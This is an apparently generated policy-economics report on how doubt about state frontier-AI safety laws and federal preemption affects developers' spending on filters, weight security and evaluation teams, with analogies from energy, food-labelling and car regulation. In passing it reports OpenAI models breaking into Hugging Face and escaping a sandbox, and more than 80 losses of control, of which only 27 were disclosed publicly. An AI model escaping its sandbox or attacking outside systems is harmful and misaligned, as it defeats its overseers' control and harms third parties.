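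The same reasoning applies to the safeguard. Suppose the law is in force this year, and the developer will learn by the end of the year whether it will remain so. There is an 80 percent chance that the law remains in force permanently and a 20 percent chance that it ends with no replacement.

- **Build now.** The first year's saving is worth 18.2. There is an 80 percent chance of four more years of savings, worth 57.6. The expected total is 64.3, which leaves a gain of 4.3 after paying 60.
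- **Wait a year.** The developer builds only if the law survives, for a gain of 15.8 a year from now. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it never builds, and for the delay, this is worth 11.5 today.

Waiting yields 7.2 more than building now, though building now would also yield a net gain. Building immediately would be the better choice only if the developer were at least about 97 percent sure that the law would survive.

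Waiting is more expensive when a duty is already in force, because the developer is exposed while it waits. If the law in the example started only in the second year, building now would save nothing in the first year, and waiting would be better by 25.4 instead of 7.2. If going without the safeguard for the first year cost 28 instead of 20, building now would be slightly better. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so developers have less reason to wait under it than under Illinois's framework duty, which starts in 2028.

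However, SB 53 prevents developers from delaying a safeguard only if they have promised it. A developer must have a framework now, but it chooses what to include. If it is unsure about a costly security program, it can leave the program out, still comply fully, and decide next year.

The value of waiting also depends on whether the safeguard's cost changes. A misuse filter might well be cheaper in a year, but security that affects a data center's layout would cost more to add after construction. In the example, if the cost rose from 60 to more than about 70, the developer would do better to build the safeguard now. The security program is therefore more likely than the filter to become a wasted investment, but a developer with a construction date has less reason to wait.

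In the example, the developer also gets a clear answer after one year. *Wait-and-See* (Stokey 2013) models a company that expects a one-time tax change but doesn't know the new rate. If the uncertainty will end fairly soon, the company stops investing, saves up its projects, and then carries them out in a burst. The result is similar if the date of the change is random but likely to come reasonably soon.

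A single event may not settle the preemption question. If Congress rejects one bill, supporters can introduce another, as they did after July 2025. A developer that waited through 2027 might be just as uncertain in 2028, and would have gone without the safeguard in the meantime. Waiting is then worth much less than 7.2. A Supreme Court ruling on the framework duty, or a federal statute with clear wording, would come closer to Stokey's single event.

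Some economists doubt that uncertain policy delays investment. *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* points out that tax rates usually stay the same for years and then jump, while prices move all the time. It argues that earlier work on uncertain prices doesn't prove that uncertain taxes cause delay. For instance, a company that expects to lose a tax credit has a reason to invest before the credit ends.

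That objection is weaker for safeguards. A company gets the benefit of a tax credit when it invests. Safeguards instead reduce its legal exposure in later years, and only while the safety law lasts, so fear of repeal gives a developer no reason to invest sooner.

The theory shows the direction of these effects better than their size. Pindyck concedes that it is "not at all clear how large these effects should be" in practice.

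### Which safeguards are sensitive to doubt

Doubt matters more the longer a safeguard has to last. If a law has an 80 percent chance of surviving each year and nothing replaces it, doubt removes 20 percent of the legal savings from a safeguard that lasts one year, 34 percent for three years, 44 percent for five and 58 percent for ten.

Doubt about a law's survival matters less if the developer can stop paying when the law falls. Suppose a filter costs 22 to build and 10 a year to run, and saves 20 a year in legal exposure. Over five years, its total cost has a present value of about 60, the same as the original safeguard, but the developer can switch it off if the law falls and save the remaining running costs. If the law has an 80 percent chance of surviving each year and nothing replaces it, the filter loses 0.8 on average, while the original safeguard, paid for entirely at the start,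 loses 17.5.

If the original safeguard also brought in 4.6 a year regardless of the law, perhaps by protecting trade secrets or satisfying European regulators, it would break even despite the doubt.

| Safeguard | Useful life | What the developer saves if the law falls | Other uses | Sensitivity to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published report on a model | Until the next model | Little, but it cost little | Informing customers and researchers | Very low |
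| Misuse filter | Months for the filter, years for the examples and test methods | Running costs and lost business | Avoiding scandals; EU duties | Low to moderate |
| Security for model weights | Five years or more | Very little | Protecting trade secrets; EU duties | High for protection beyond commercial need, low for the rest |
| Evaluation team | Years, as its experience grows | Salaries, but not hiring and training costs | Finding product faults; EU duties | Moderate |

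The published report isn't a safeguard investment and is in the table only for comparison. The evaluation team is harder to classify. Pindyck counts hiring and training among the costs that a company can't fully recover. A biologist who tests whether a model can help design a virus may not be much use elsewhere in the business, but someone who tests whether models follow instructions probably would be. Doubt about the law should therefore make a developer more reluctant to hire the biologist than the other tester.

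Most weight security would make sense without any state law, since a developer's models are among its most valuable assets. Doubt about whether state laws will last mainly affects spending on the additional protection against foreign intelligence services, which a company might skip if it cared only about its own losses. A thief could use a stolen model to attack people unconnected to the developer, and the developer would not bear most of that harm.

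Doubt about whether the law will survive discourages spending on secure data centers more than on filters, but losing the law would affect filters more. A developer would have a reason to turn off a filter once the law fell, whereas removing a data center's protections would save little, so most of them would probably remain. Rodrik makes a similar point about reforms, which can collapse but leave investments in place.

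### How much of the 20 comes from the law

In the calculation so far, the whole saving of 20 a year comes from the state law. That share is almost certainly far too high. If a unit is $1 million, the safeguard would have to save the developer from twenty maximum California fines every year for the law to account for the whole saving.

A developer also won't pay more for a safeguard than for the cheapest other way to avoid the same exposure. Under SB 53, it can often amend its framework so that it no longer promises the safeguard. If the legal work and bad publicity from the amendment would cost 8, SB 53 could add at most 8 in total to the case for the safeguard, compared with 75.8 in the example, however large the fines were.

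The law's drafters expected little more than this. The California State Assembly committee that analyzed SB 53 said the bill took a "very light-touch approach". In the act's findings, the Legislature declared that it intended to increase transparency and that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

Suppose the safeguard is still worth 20 a year, but only part of that depends on the state law and the rest would continue without it. With 80 percent survival and no replacement, the total value changes like this:

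| Yearly saving that depends on the law | Other yearly benefits | Total value under doubt | Worth building at a cost of 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 42.5 | No |
| 10 | 10 | 59.1 | Just short |
| 5 | 15 | 67.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 18 | 72.5 | Yes |
| 0 | 20 | 75.8 | Yes |

Doubt changes this decision only if the law accounts for more than about 9.5 of the 20. For SB 53 and a large developer, 1 or 2 seems a fairer guess, including the embarrassment of being sued under the law. Doubt would then reduce the safeguard's value by 2 to 4 percent. That could still change a decision that was already very close, but it would rarely be the main reason for rejecting a safeguard.

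Some of the other 18 or 19 is also legal exposure, but under laws that would outlast SB 53. The clearest example is California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which rests on general law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for penalties from each of two defendants, restitution and the surrender of profits. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that it also wants a judge to make the company change its practices. An order to change how a company tests its models could cost far more than an SB 53 fine.

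This exposure is also an imperfect incentive to invest in safeguards. Part of the state's case is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had disclosed only 27 publicly, Xinhua reports. A developer could reduce its exposure to such a claim by disclosing more or reassuring the public less, without making its tests safer. The public nuisance claim would be harder to avoid that way, because it concerns the danger itself.

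There is a better case that state law matters because it may become stricter. Senator Gounardes's bill would have New York set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a state adopts standards strict enough to make the safeguard worth another 18 a year from the third year on. That prospect is worth 9.2 today, while an existing law that supplies 2 a year is worth 7.6, even if it is certain to last. On these figures, if a developer came to expect a permanent ceiling, losing the prospect of stricter standards would reduce its incentive to invest more than losing the existing law would.

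### Spending to head off a stricter law

A developer may also invest in safeguards to stop a stricter law from passing. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) develops this theory for pollution. People who want regulation have to organize, lobby and win votes, which takes money and effort. If companies clean up enough on their own, a law would add too little to justify that effort, and the companies escape regulation. They will do this if the voluntary measures cost them less than the law would.

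Suppose that, with no safeguards in place, safety advocates value a strict state law at 50. Each unit of protection that developers already provide reduces that value by 1. Winning the law costs the advocates 30. The developers then have to provide 20 units of protection to keep the advocates from pursuing it.

Preemption changes this in two ways. Under a ceiling, advocates have to persuade Congress, which is harder than persuading one state. Federal duties may also provide some of the protection advocates want. The table assumes that winning a strict federal law costs advocates 60, and that any federal duties provide 10 units of protection.

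| Federal law | Protection it requires | Cost to advocates of a stricter law | Voluntary protection needed to deter them | Total protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Ceiling with no duties | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Ceiling with duties | 10 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Floor with duties | 10 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

With a ceiling, developers have no reason to do more than federal law requires, because the advocates lack the resources to demand it. So total protection can fall even when Congress adds new duties. With a floor, the federal duties replace some voluntary protection, but the threat of state action keeps the total at 20 units. If the federal duties alone provided more than 20 units, a ceiling would leave people better protected than they are now.

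The effect also depends on how the ceiling is designed. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, so advocates could press the department instead of Congress. That should cost them much less than 60 and would preserve some of developers' motive to spend voluntarily. A three-year moratorium would weaken that motive less than a permanent ceiling, especially near its end, when developers would want a good record to show state legislators.

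Doubt can reduce voluntary protection before any ceiling passes. If advocates think there is a 20 percent chance that Congress will displace whatever state law they win and put nothing in its place, that law is worth less to them. Developers then need to provide only 12.5 units of protection, instead of 20, to deter them from pursuing it. But states passed more AI laws in 2026 despite the federal threats, so advocates don't seem to have been discouraged much.

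Some data support the theory. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew. They measured that threat by membership in conservation groups, which isn't ideal because places with many conservationists may also have customers and workers who press companies directly.

Frontier AI differs from pollution in ways that probably weaken the motive. If Anthropic's spending persuades a legislature to hold back, OpenAI and Google benefit without paying for it, so each company has a reason to leave the spending to the others. This problem should be smaller among a few large developers than among thousands of factories.

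Advocates respond only to protection they can see. US law makes many factories report their toxic releases publicly, but much of what a developer does to protect model weights has to stay secret, so it does little to reassure a legislator. A published test of a misuse filter does more. If a court struck down SB 53's duties to publish frameworks and risk summaries, developers would find it easier to look careful without spending much, and their voluntary motive to spend on safeguards would weaken along with the legal one.

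## What happened to investment in other industries when a law's survival was in doubt

When a law's survival was in doubt, companies in other industries usually postponed the long-lived projects that depended on it, or complied in a cheaper way that they could reverse. They mostly went ahead with cheap changes, though often at the last moment, and some of those changes stayed in place after the law ended. Doubt has also sped up investment, as when US wind developers rushed to build because a tax credit was about to expire.

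The investment model in the previous section predicts most of these effects, but its numbers were invented. Studies of wind farms and coal plants, and three state laws that came under federal attack, give a rough idea of how large the effects are in practice.

### Renewable energy mandates in states with a record of reversal

Many US states require electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. A company that builds a wind farm to meet this requirement has to worry that the state will repeal the requirement, because the farm lasts for decades and is expensive to move. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, tested whether that worry leads companies to build less.

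Since worry is hard to measure, Fabrizio used each state's record. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight of them later repealed those laws. A state that had reversed one big energy policy might well reverse another. Fabrizio (2011), in *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, an earlier version of the study, compares how much new renewable capacity companies added each year before and after a mandate, using data on individual plants from 1990 to 2010:

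| States with a renewable mandate | Yearly additions before | Yearly additions after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeal of electricity restructuring | 28 megawatts | 204 megawatts | 176 megawatts |
| Repealed electricity restructuring | 45 megawatts | 108 megawatts | 63 megawatts |

The increase in investment after a mandate was 64 percent smaller in states with a record of reversal. In Fabrizio's regression, which controls for electricity prices, existing capacity, politics and other differences, such a record is associated with about 74 percent less investment after a mandate. The standard error implies a wide range, from about 42 to 88 percent.

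A second result helps explain the first. In states with a record of reversal, developers responded much less than developers elsewhere to unmet demand created by the state's own mandate, but about as much to unmet demand in the surrounding region. A wind farm that can sell to neighboring states depends less on one legislature. Similarly, a safeguard that European regulators also require keeps much of its value if SB 53 no longer applies.

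The study has only 26 yearly observations from states that had both a mandate and a record of reversal, and those states might have deterred investors for some other reason. Fabrizio looked for differences in the mandates and found none, and got consistent results after predicting the repeals from features such as elected utility commissioners. But the study doesn't establish whether the findings apply outside electricity. Power developers also had little reason to expect a federal mandate if a state repealed its own, so the result is most relevant to the case where nothing replaces a state AI law.

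By 2010, Texas had far exceeded its renewable energy target for 2015, while Ontario had barely reached half of its target for 2010. Holburn (2012) similarly attributes part of this gap to higher regulatory risk in Ontario. The comparison is weak evidence because the two places differ in many other ways.

### The wind tax credit that kept expiring

The federal production tax credit pays wind farms for each unit of electricity they generate in their first ten years, if they start operating before a deadline. From 1999 to 2006, Congress renewed it five times, for a year or two at a time and usually after it had lapsed. According to industry figures, new wind capacity fell by 93 percent in 2000, 73 percent in 2002 and 77 percent in 2004.

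The obvious explanation is that wind farms didn't pay without the credit. Barradale (2010), in *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment*, argues that the real cause was doubt about whether the credit would return. Most developers sold their power to a utility under a long contract, often for 20 years. Suppose that power costs 5 cents a unit to produce and the credit is worth 2 cents:

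- If the credit is certain, the developer can accept 3 cents, and the two sides sign at that price.
- If the credit has gone for good, they sign at 5 cents, provided the power is worth that much to the utility.
- If nobody knows, the developer's lenders assume there will be no credit, so it can't accept less than 5 cents. The utility won't pay more than 3, because the developer would pocket the difference if Congress renewed the credit. Both sides wait.

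Barradale's *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment*, an earlier version of the paper, has some evidence that contracts worked this way. In 2005 one utility asked each bidder for two prices, with and without the credit, and according to its representative the difference was exactly the credit's value. Barradale also surveyed people who had attended wind energy conferences, asking them to imagine that the credit had gone forever. Of these, 91 percent still expected some new projects, and on average they expected a third as many as with the credit.

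That last figure supports a weaker claim than Barradale's. If permanently losing the credit would have cut projects by two-thirds, then falls of 73 to 93 percent were only somewhat worse. Doubt probably deepened the slumps, but many wind farms also needed the money. The survey had a response rate of 8 to 9 percent, and its respondents had an interest in making wind power look viable.

The bargaining problem also requires two parties, and an AI developer that builds its own data center has nobody to bargain with over the value of a law. But a developer that rents computers might get into a similar standoff with their owner over who pays for extra security.

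Chen (2024), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, finds that doubt about the same credit sped up investment. After one lapse, developers behaved as if renewal had only a 30 percent chance, so they hurried to finish projects before the deadline. Chen's model suggests that without this doubt they would have started 53 percent fewer projects in 2011 and 24 percent more per year from 2012 to 2018. They would have started about the same number over the whole period, but with newer turbines and 6 percent more capacity.

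Barradale's and Chen's findings are compatible, since a slump tends to follow a rush to meet a deadline. The rush is less relevant to AI, because building a safeguard before preemption doesn't secure years of benefits the way finishing a wind farm before the deadline did. A state could create a similar incentive by paying part of a safeguard's cost upfront.

### Coal plants waiting for a court

Pollution controls are closer to AI safeguards than wind farms are, because a company pays for them mainly to protect other people. The Clean Air Interstate Rule, a federal rule on power plant emissions, faced a legal challenge that made some plants less likely than others to have to comply. *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey 2017) found that the plants less likely to be covered installed fewer capital-intensive controls and cut their pollution less. When the court let the rule take effect, many of these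 plants switched to capital-intensive controls. In the paper's first draft, Dorsey estimated the extra compliance cost at $386 million.

Coal plant owners who doubted the rule would survive still cut pollution, but they avoided commitments they would regret if it fell. A plant can burn low-sulfur coal, which raises its fuel bill but needs far less construction than a scrubber. An AI developer with similar doubts would favor a misuse filter over a more secure data center, but might find it harder than a coal plant did to move to the costlier option later.

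### Vermont's food labels

In May 2014 Vermont became the first state to require labels on food made with genetic engineering. MPR News' *How little Vermont got big food companies to label GMOs* (2016) describes how General Mills, Mars and Kellogg came to label their products nationwide. General Mills explained that separate labels for one state would significantly raise its costs. The companies could have separated Vermont's supply had they been willing to pay for it, and a federal judge relied on this in rejecting most of the industry's interstate commerce claims, according to *District court largely upholds mandatory GE disclosures* (2015).

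The new labels themselves were cheap. Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont company that backed the law, told the court that changing its packaging would cost $500 per product and take six months from redesign to store shelf. The fine was $1,000 per product per day, according to Reuters' *GMO labels spread as U.S. congressional effort to halt them fades* (2016). Even at twenty times Ben & Jerry's estimate, a new label would have cost the same as ten days of fines.

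Manufacturers were more worried that the labels would scare customers away. VTDigger's *Obama signs into law new federal food labeling requirements* (2016) cites an Environmental Working Group estimate that they spent more than $100 million in 2015 lobbying Congress to block labeling. The group campaigned for labels, so its estimate may be high. At Ben & Jerry's relabeling cost per product, $100 million would have relabeled 200,000 products.

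Although the change was cheap, the big companies committed to it late. General Mills, Mars and Kellogg announced it in March 2016, shortly after a bill to override Vermont's law stalled in the Senate and less than four months before the July 1 deadline. They had presumably prepared earlier, because packaging changes take time. In June, Star Tribune's *Food companies appear resigned to GMO labeling* (2016) quoted a business professor who contrasted Mars with Hershey, which had not switched. Coca-Cola chose to keep some products out of Vermont.

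Three of the five companies that had announced labels planned to keep using genetically modified ingredients, according to Agri-Pulse's *Some food giants will keep using biotech despite labeling* (2016). The law had led them to change only how they described their products, and SB 53 directly requires no more than that of an AI developer with modest safeguards.

President Obama signed a federal law on labeling genetically engineered food on July 29, 2016, and Vermont stopped enforcing its own on August 2, according to the Vermont Attorney General's *GE Food Labeling Rule* (2020). The Vermont Retail Grocers Association complained that its members had spent a significant amount to comply with a law that lasted three or four weeks. Consumerist's *Grocery Association To Vermont Stores* (2016) reported that Campbell and Mars would keep their labels for the time being, and Campbell was still using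 its label in March 2017, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Campbell's Soup works with federal agencies to craft national GMO label* (2017). Campbell had supported mandatory labels before Vermont's deadline, so it had reasons besides the state law to keep them.

The federal replacement took much longer than Congress had planned. The law gave the Department of Agriculture two years to write the rules, but companies did not have to comply until January 1, 2022 (Jones Day, *Are Your Labels Up to Date?*, 2022). The rules were also weaker. Manufacturers may use an electronic code instead of words, and they do not have to disclose highly refined ingredients such as corn oil and sugar if no modified DNA remains (Alliance for Science, *Understanding the new US bioengineered disclosure*, 2022).

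Food companies' behavior was mixed after the federal rules took effect. For the consumer group CSPI's *Who's labeling what*, a member of the group checked two supermarkets after that date and found that General Mills, Kellogg and Campbell printed the disclosure in words. ConAgra and PepsiCo, which owns Frito-Lay, used codes that shoppers had to scan, although ConAgra and Frito-Lay had both labeled products nationwide to comply with Vermont's law.

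The gap of more than five years casts doubt on the investment model's assumption that a replacement arrives at once. A gap that long would leave a five-year safeguard without legal backing for its whole life, even if the probability of replacement were 100 percent. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to publish frameworks within a year at most, but the Agriculture Department also had a deadline, and the gap still lasted more than five years.

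Vermont's GMO labeling law affected the federal law that replaced it. In June 2016, Scott Faber of the Environmental Working Group argued that so many companies had changed their packaging that any federal deal would have to include mandatory labels. He was partly right, because Congress made disclosure mandatory but let companies use QR codes instead of printed labels. Early compliance with a state law can therefore strengthen the federal law that replaces it.

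### California's car rules

The Clean Air Act bars states from setting emission standards for new cars, but it lets California do so with a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Other states may copy California's rules. California and the states that do so account for roughly a third of US car sales. In September 2019 the first Trump administration withdrew the waiver for California's greenhouse gas standards and its electric-car quota.

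Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen had announced a deal with California two months earlier, and Volvo joined later. They promised to cut the emissions of their new cars by 3.7 percent a year nationwide for the 2022 to 2026 model years. This was less than the roughly 5 percent President Obama's rules had required, but far more than the 1.5 percent the federal government adopted in 2020. General Motors (GM), Toyota and Fiat Chrysler backed the Trump administration in court. GM switched sides within weeks of President Biden's election.

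The five companies responded to doubt in a way the investment model leaves out, by signing a contract with California. Carmakers plan vehicles years ahead, and the contract gave the five a known target whichever side won in court. California could try the same with AI developers. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and OpenAI has already accepted safety terms in its 2025 agreement with the state. It is hard to know how well the car deals would have held up on their own, because the Biden administration soon set stricter federal standards and restored the waiver in 2022.

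California's next rule would have required 35 percent of new cars to be zero-emission in the 2026 model year, rising to 100 percent by 2035. In 2025 Congress canceled the federal waiver the rule depended on, using the Congressional Review Act, which lets simple majorities overturn recent federal agency rules. California and ten other states sued on the day President Trump signed the resolution. A budget law then ended the $7,500 tax credit for buyers of electric cars after September 2025 and cut the fines for missing federal fuel-economy standards to zero. Congress could not use the Congressional Review Act against SB 53, which doesn't depend on a federal waiver.

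Carmakers retreated sharply from electric vehicles. In December 2025 Ford announced charges of about $19.5 billion, stopped making its all-electric pickup truck and decided to convert a Kentucky battery factory to make storage batteries for the power grid. GM took charges of about $7.6 billion for 2025 and switched a Michigan factory planned for electric trucks to gasoline models. Honda had already cut its planned spending on electrification by 30 percent. Stellantis, the successor to Fiat Chrysler, had promised California in 2024 to meet the state's electric-car quota through 2030 even if California could no longer enforce it, but in February 2026 it announced charges of about €22 billion, largely tied to electric vehicles.

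These losses had several causes, so they don't measure the effect of doubt about California's rules. The quota, the tax credit and the federal fines all ended within a few months, and demand was already lower than the industry had expected. Ford blamed weak demand and high costs as well as changes in regulation. Carmakers had made most of their large commitments after the 2019 attack on the waiver, when they could see Tesla's growth and strict rules in Europe and China. They invested despite the legal doubt because they expected to make money, and they pulled back when the rules ended and they no longer expected to. The factories were partly reusable, but the write-downs show that much of the spending could not be recovered.

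James Stock, a Harvard economist, expects a company considering an electric-car factory during a debate over subsidies to wait. DeSmith reports in *Climate policy uncertainty is bad for the economy* that Stock and his colleagues link a 50 percent rise in climate policy uncertainty between 2016 and 2020 to a 2 percent fall in private investment. That figure is an average for the whole economy in years that also had trade disputes, so it is weak evidence about any one industry. But it is a useful check on Fabrizio's much larger figure, which applies only to investment that depended heavily on one law.

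GM is also a counterexample to Rodrik's idea that companies defend a policy once they have invested in response to it. GM had spent billions on electric cars, but in 2025 it asked its employees to lobby against California's quota, which required more electric sales than the company expected to make. An AI developer with good safeguards might likewise oppose a state law that required slightly more than the developer already had in place.

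### California's net neutrality law

California's SB 822, signed in September 2018, bars internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites or charging them for faster delivery. It also restricts zero-rating, which exempts favored services from customers' data limits. The Justice Department sued within hours, arguing that the FCC's repeal of similar federal rules prevented states from adopting their own. California agreed not to enforce the law while the *Mozilla* case was pending.

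The Biden administration dropped the federal suit in February 2021. Later that month a judge refused the industry's request to block the law, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in January 2022. The law therefore survived partly on its merits and partly because of an election. California could not enforce it until March 2021, two and a half years after passing it. A weak federal suit against SB 53 could suspend it for a similar period if California made the same bargain.

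Providers could comply without spending much, because the law mostly banned certain practices. The clearest change came from AT&T, which had exempted its own video service, HBO Max, from mobile data limits. It ended such exemptions nationwide in March 2021, saying that "the Internet does not recognize state borders". AT&T could have reversed this change cheaply. The law has stayed in force, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept the change without it.

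### How well the comparison fits AI safeguards

| | Wind farms | Vermont labels | California car rules | Net neutrality | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life of the investment | About 30 years | Until the next redesign | Several years for a model, decades for a factory | Hardly any investment | Months for a filter, five years or more for weight security |
| Companies affected | Many | Many | About 20 | A few large ones, many small | A handful |
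| Size of penalties | Varies by state | $1,000 per product per day | Up to $20,000 per missing electric car | No special fine | Up to $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in Illinois |
| Technical change | Steady | Slow | Fast, especially in batteries | Moderate | Very fast |
| Can the product differ by state? | Yes | Yes, at a high cost | Partly, since a company can sell some models only where it must | Yes, but awkwardly | Filters can; weight security can't |

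The frontier AI framework looks most like Vermont's GMO label. A framework costs little compared with the fine for not having one, and a developer is unlikely to write a separate version for each state. Doubt about the laws' survival should not stop developers from publishing frameworks, and many would probably keep some version if the laws were no longer in force. They might well choose a less convenient or less detailed form, as ConAgra and PepsiCo did.

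Investing in model-weight security beyond a company's commercial needs seems more like building a wind farm to meet one state's mandate or installing a scrubber at a coal plant. But the fines that enforce it are much weaker than those under Vermont's labeling law, where a single day's fine exceeded the estimated cost of a label.

Fast technical change makes waiting attractive when better equipment is on the way, as it was for wind developers. But an AI developer that releases a new model every few months can't wait for next year's filter to protect a model it releases now. The value of waiting is therefore smaller for filters than the wind studies suggest, and larger for data center security, where a company can wait for the next building.

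Fabrizio's result provides a rough check on the earlier estimate that doubt about a law's survival reduces a safeguard's value by 2 to 4 percent. Such doubt seemed to remove 64 percent of state laws' effect on investment in wind farms and other renewable plants. If it does the same to SB 53, and SB 53 supplies 5 to 10 percent of the financial case for a safeguard, doubt weakens that case by about 3 to 6 percent. The loss would be far larger for a law that required expensive protections, because companies would then build them mainly to comply.

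## What AI developers did while the laws were under threat

AI developers' biggest public safeguard decisions since May 2025 followed new model abilities, incidents and competition more closely than state law. SB 53 did get companies to publish compliance documents, despite the federal threats. There is no publicly known case in which a developer appears to have postponed a safeguard because it doubted a state law would last. But companies rarely announce what they decided not to build, so this is only weak evidence that doubt had no effect.

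### Safeguard decisions and the legal calendar

The last column gives the most likely main reason for each decision, which is a matter of judgment.

| Date | Developer's decision | State of the laws | Most likely main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to February 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish their first safety frameworks | No state frontier law; Newsom vetoes SB 1047 in September 2024 | Reputation and public promises |
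| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic adds stricter misuse filters and weight security for Claude Opus 4 | The House passes the ten-year moratorium the same day | New capability |
| July 2025 | OpenAI applies its "high" biology protections to ChatGPT agent | The Senate has just removed the moratorium | New capability |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes a safety policy | SB 53 is still a bill | Earlier promises and EU rules |
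| December 19, 2025 | Anthropic publishes its SB 53 framework | Eight days after the executive order; Hochul signs the RAISE Act the same day | State law |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to pause | SB 53 is in force | Competition |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts access to Mythos | No federal safety law; the White House wants preemption | New capability |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some work on its Astra model | The FRONTIER Act is before the House | Incident and new capability |
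| November 30, 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | The midterms have made a bare moratorium unlikely | New capability and reputation |

The best evidence that developers will pay for safeguards without a state law is Anthropic's decision on May 22, 2025, before California had passed SB 53. The company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give serious help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon. So, under a policy it had first published in 2023, it added filters against such requests and tightened security for the model's weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

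The new security standard was not designed to stop the most capable foreign intelligence services. This fits the earlier prediction that a developer will protect its models as much as its business requires and may skip extra protection that mainly benefits outsiders. The incentive to add that protection would have to come from state law, and none of the three state laws requires it.

Anthropic most likely published a compliance framework in December 2025 because of state law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes the framework as the first from a major AI company. It covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. Anthropic could have waited to see whether the new executive order would lead to a lawsuit against California, but writing the framework required few resources and the deadline was less than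 two weeks away.

Publishing the framework was also easy because, as Anthropic had said when it endorsed SB 53, the law would "formalize practices" that many developers already followed. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. Developers' behavior may therefore match the state laws mainly because legislators wrote existing industry practices into them.

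In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training or releasing more dangerous models if its protections were not ready, whatever its rivals did. It had concluded that pausing alone would do little good if others kept going. Competition explains this change better than doubt about whether SB 53 would survive, since the law never required a pause.

SB 53 did not prevent the change either. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (2025), Anthropic had argued in December that the law would keep companies from abandoning their transparency commitments "quietly". Anthropic announced the February change openly. It had also written its California framework separately from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pause commitment. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its frontier AI framework, but that duty may not cover a promise that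 appears only in another company policy.

In April, Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of the model's ability to find software flaws. It widened access for defensive cybersecurity work on June 2, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). The federal export-control order came ten days later. Anthropic's decisions depended on what the model could do and what federal officials would tolerate. SB 53 would have let Anthropic release Mythos to everyone, as long as the release was consistent with the company's own framework.

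OpenAI's pause in August is harder to classify. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company stopped some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI had found that Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face the month before. These two facts are probably enough to explain the pause.

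But state law may also have played a part. OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for halting development of a model with "critical" cyber abilities until suitable controls existed. If that commitment still applied in August 2026, SB 53 had made it a legal duty. To set it aside, OpenAI would first have had to amend the framework and publish its reasons, in the weeks when state officials were asking about the attack.

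Anthropic's November delay is the clearest case of a developer accepting a cost that no law imposed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would start training its next model in January, at least six weeks late, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the delay cost the company only 1 percent of that six-week revenue, the loss would equal 78 maximum fines under SB 53.

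Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution may help it with customers and regulators. It therefore had a commercial reason for the delay as well as a safety one, though that doesn't make the delay insincere.

State law was the main reason for only one of the nine decisions. The list probably understates state law's influence, because news reports cover new models and broken promises but seldom cover the staff who prepare incident reports or the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires large developers to provide for employees' concerns.

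### What the companies promised, and how it changed

All five leading American developers had published safety policies when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, but the policies committed them to different things.

| Company and policy | Main commitments when SB 53 passed | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Stronger filters and weight security past set danger thresholds; a pause if they were not ready | Weaker on pausing; added regular public risk reports |
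| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Protections before releasing a "high" risk model, and during development of a "critical" one | Weaker on pausing |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Tests for critical capability levels, with a recommended level of security for each | Weaker on pausing |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | No release at "high" risk and a halt to development at "critical" risk, for cyber, chemical and biological threats | Weaker on pausing |
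| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Limits on how often a model may answer restricted requests or lie on an honesty benchmark | A framework for SB 53 that Bullock considers bare |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, assesses leading AI companies in its AI Safety Index. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it may judge such changes harshly, but Anthropic's February decision is not in dispute.

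Some of these policies were already easy to loosen. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. One company's decision to drop protections could therefore lead another to weaken its own, even if state law stayed the same.

SB 53 probably made the policies broader even as the companies were weakening their most demanding promises. Meta's February 2025 policy, for example, did not cover nuclear threats or loss of control, but California's definition of catastrophic risk includes both. To comply, Meta had to explain how it handled these dangers, though the law did not require it to handle them well.

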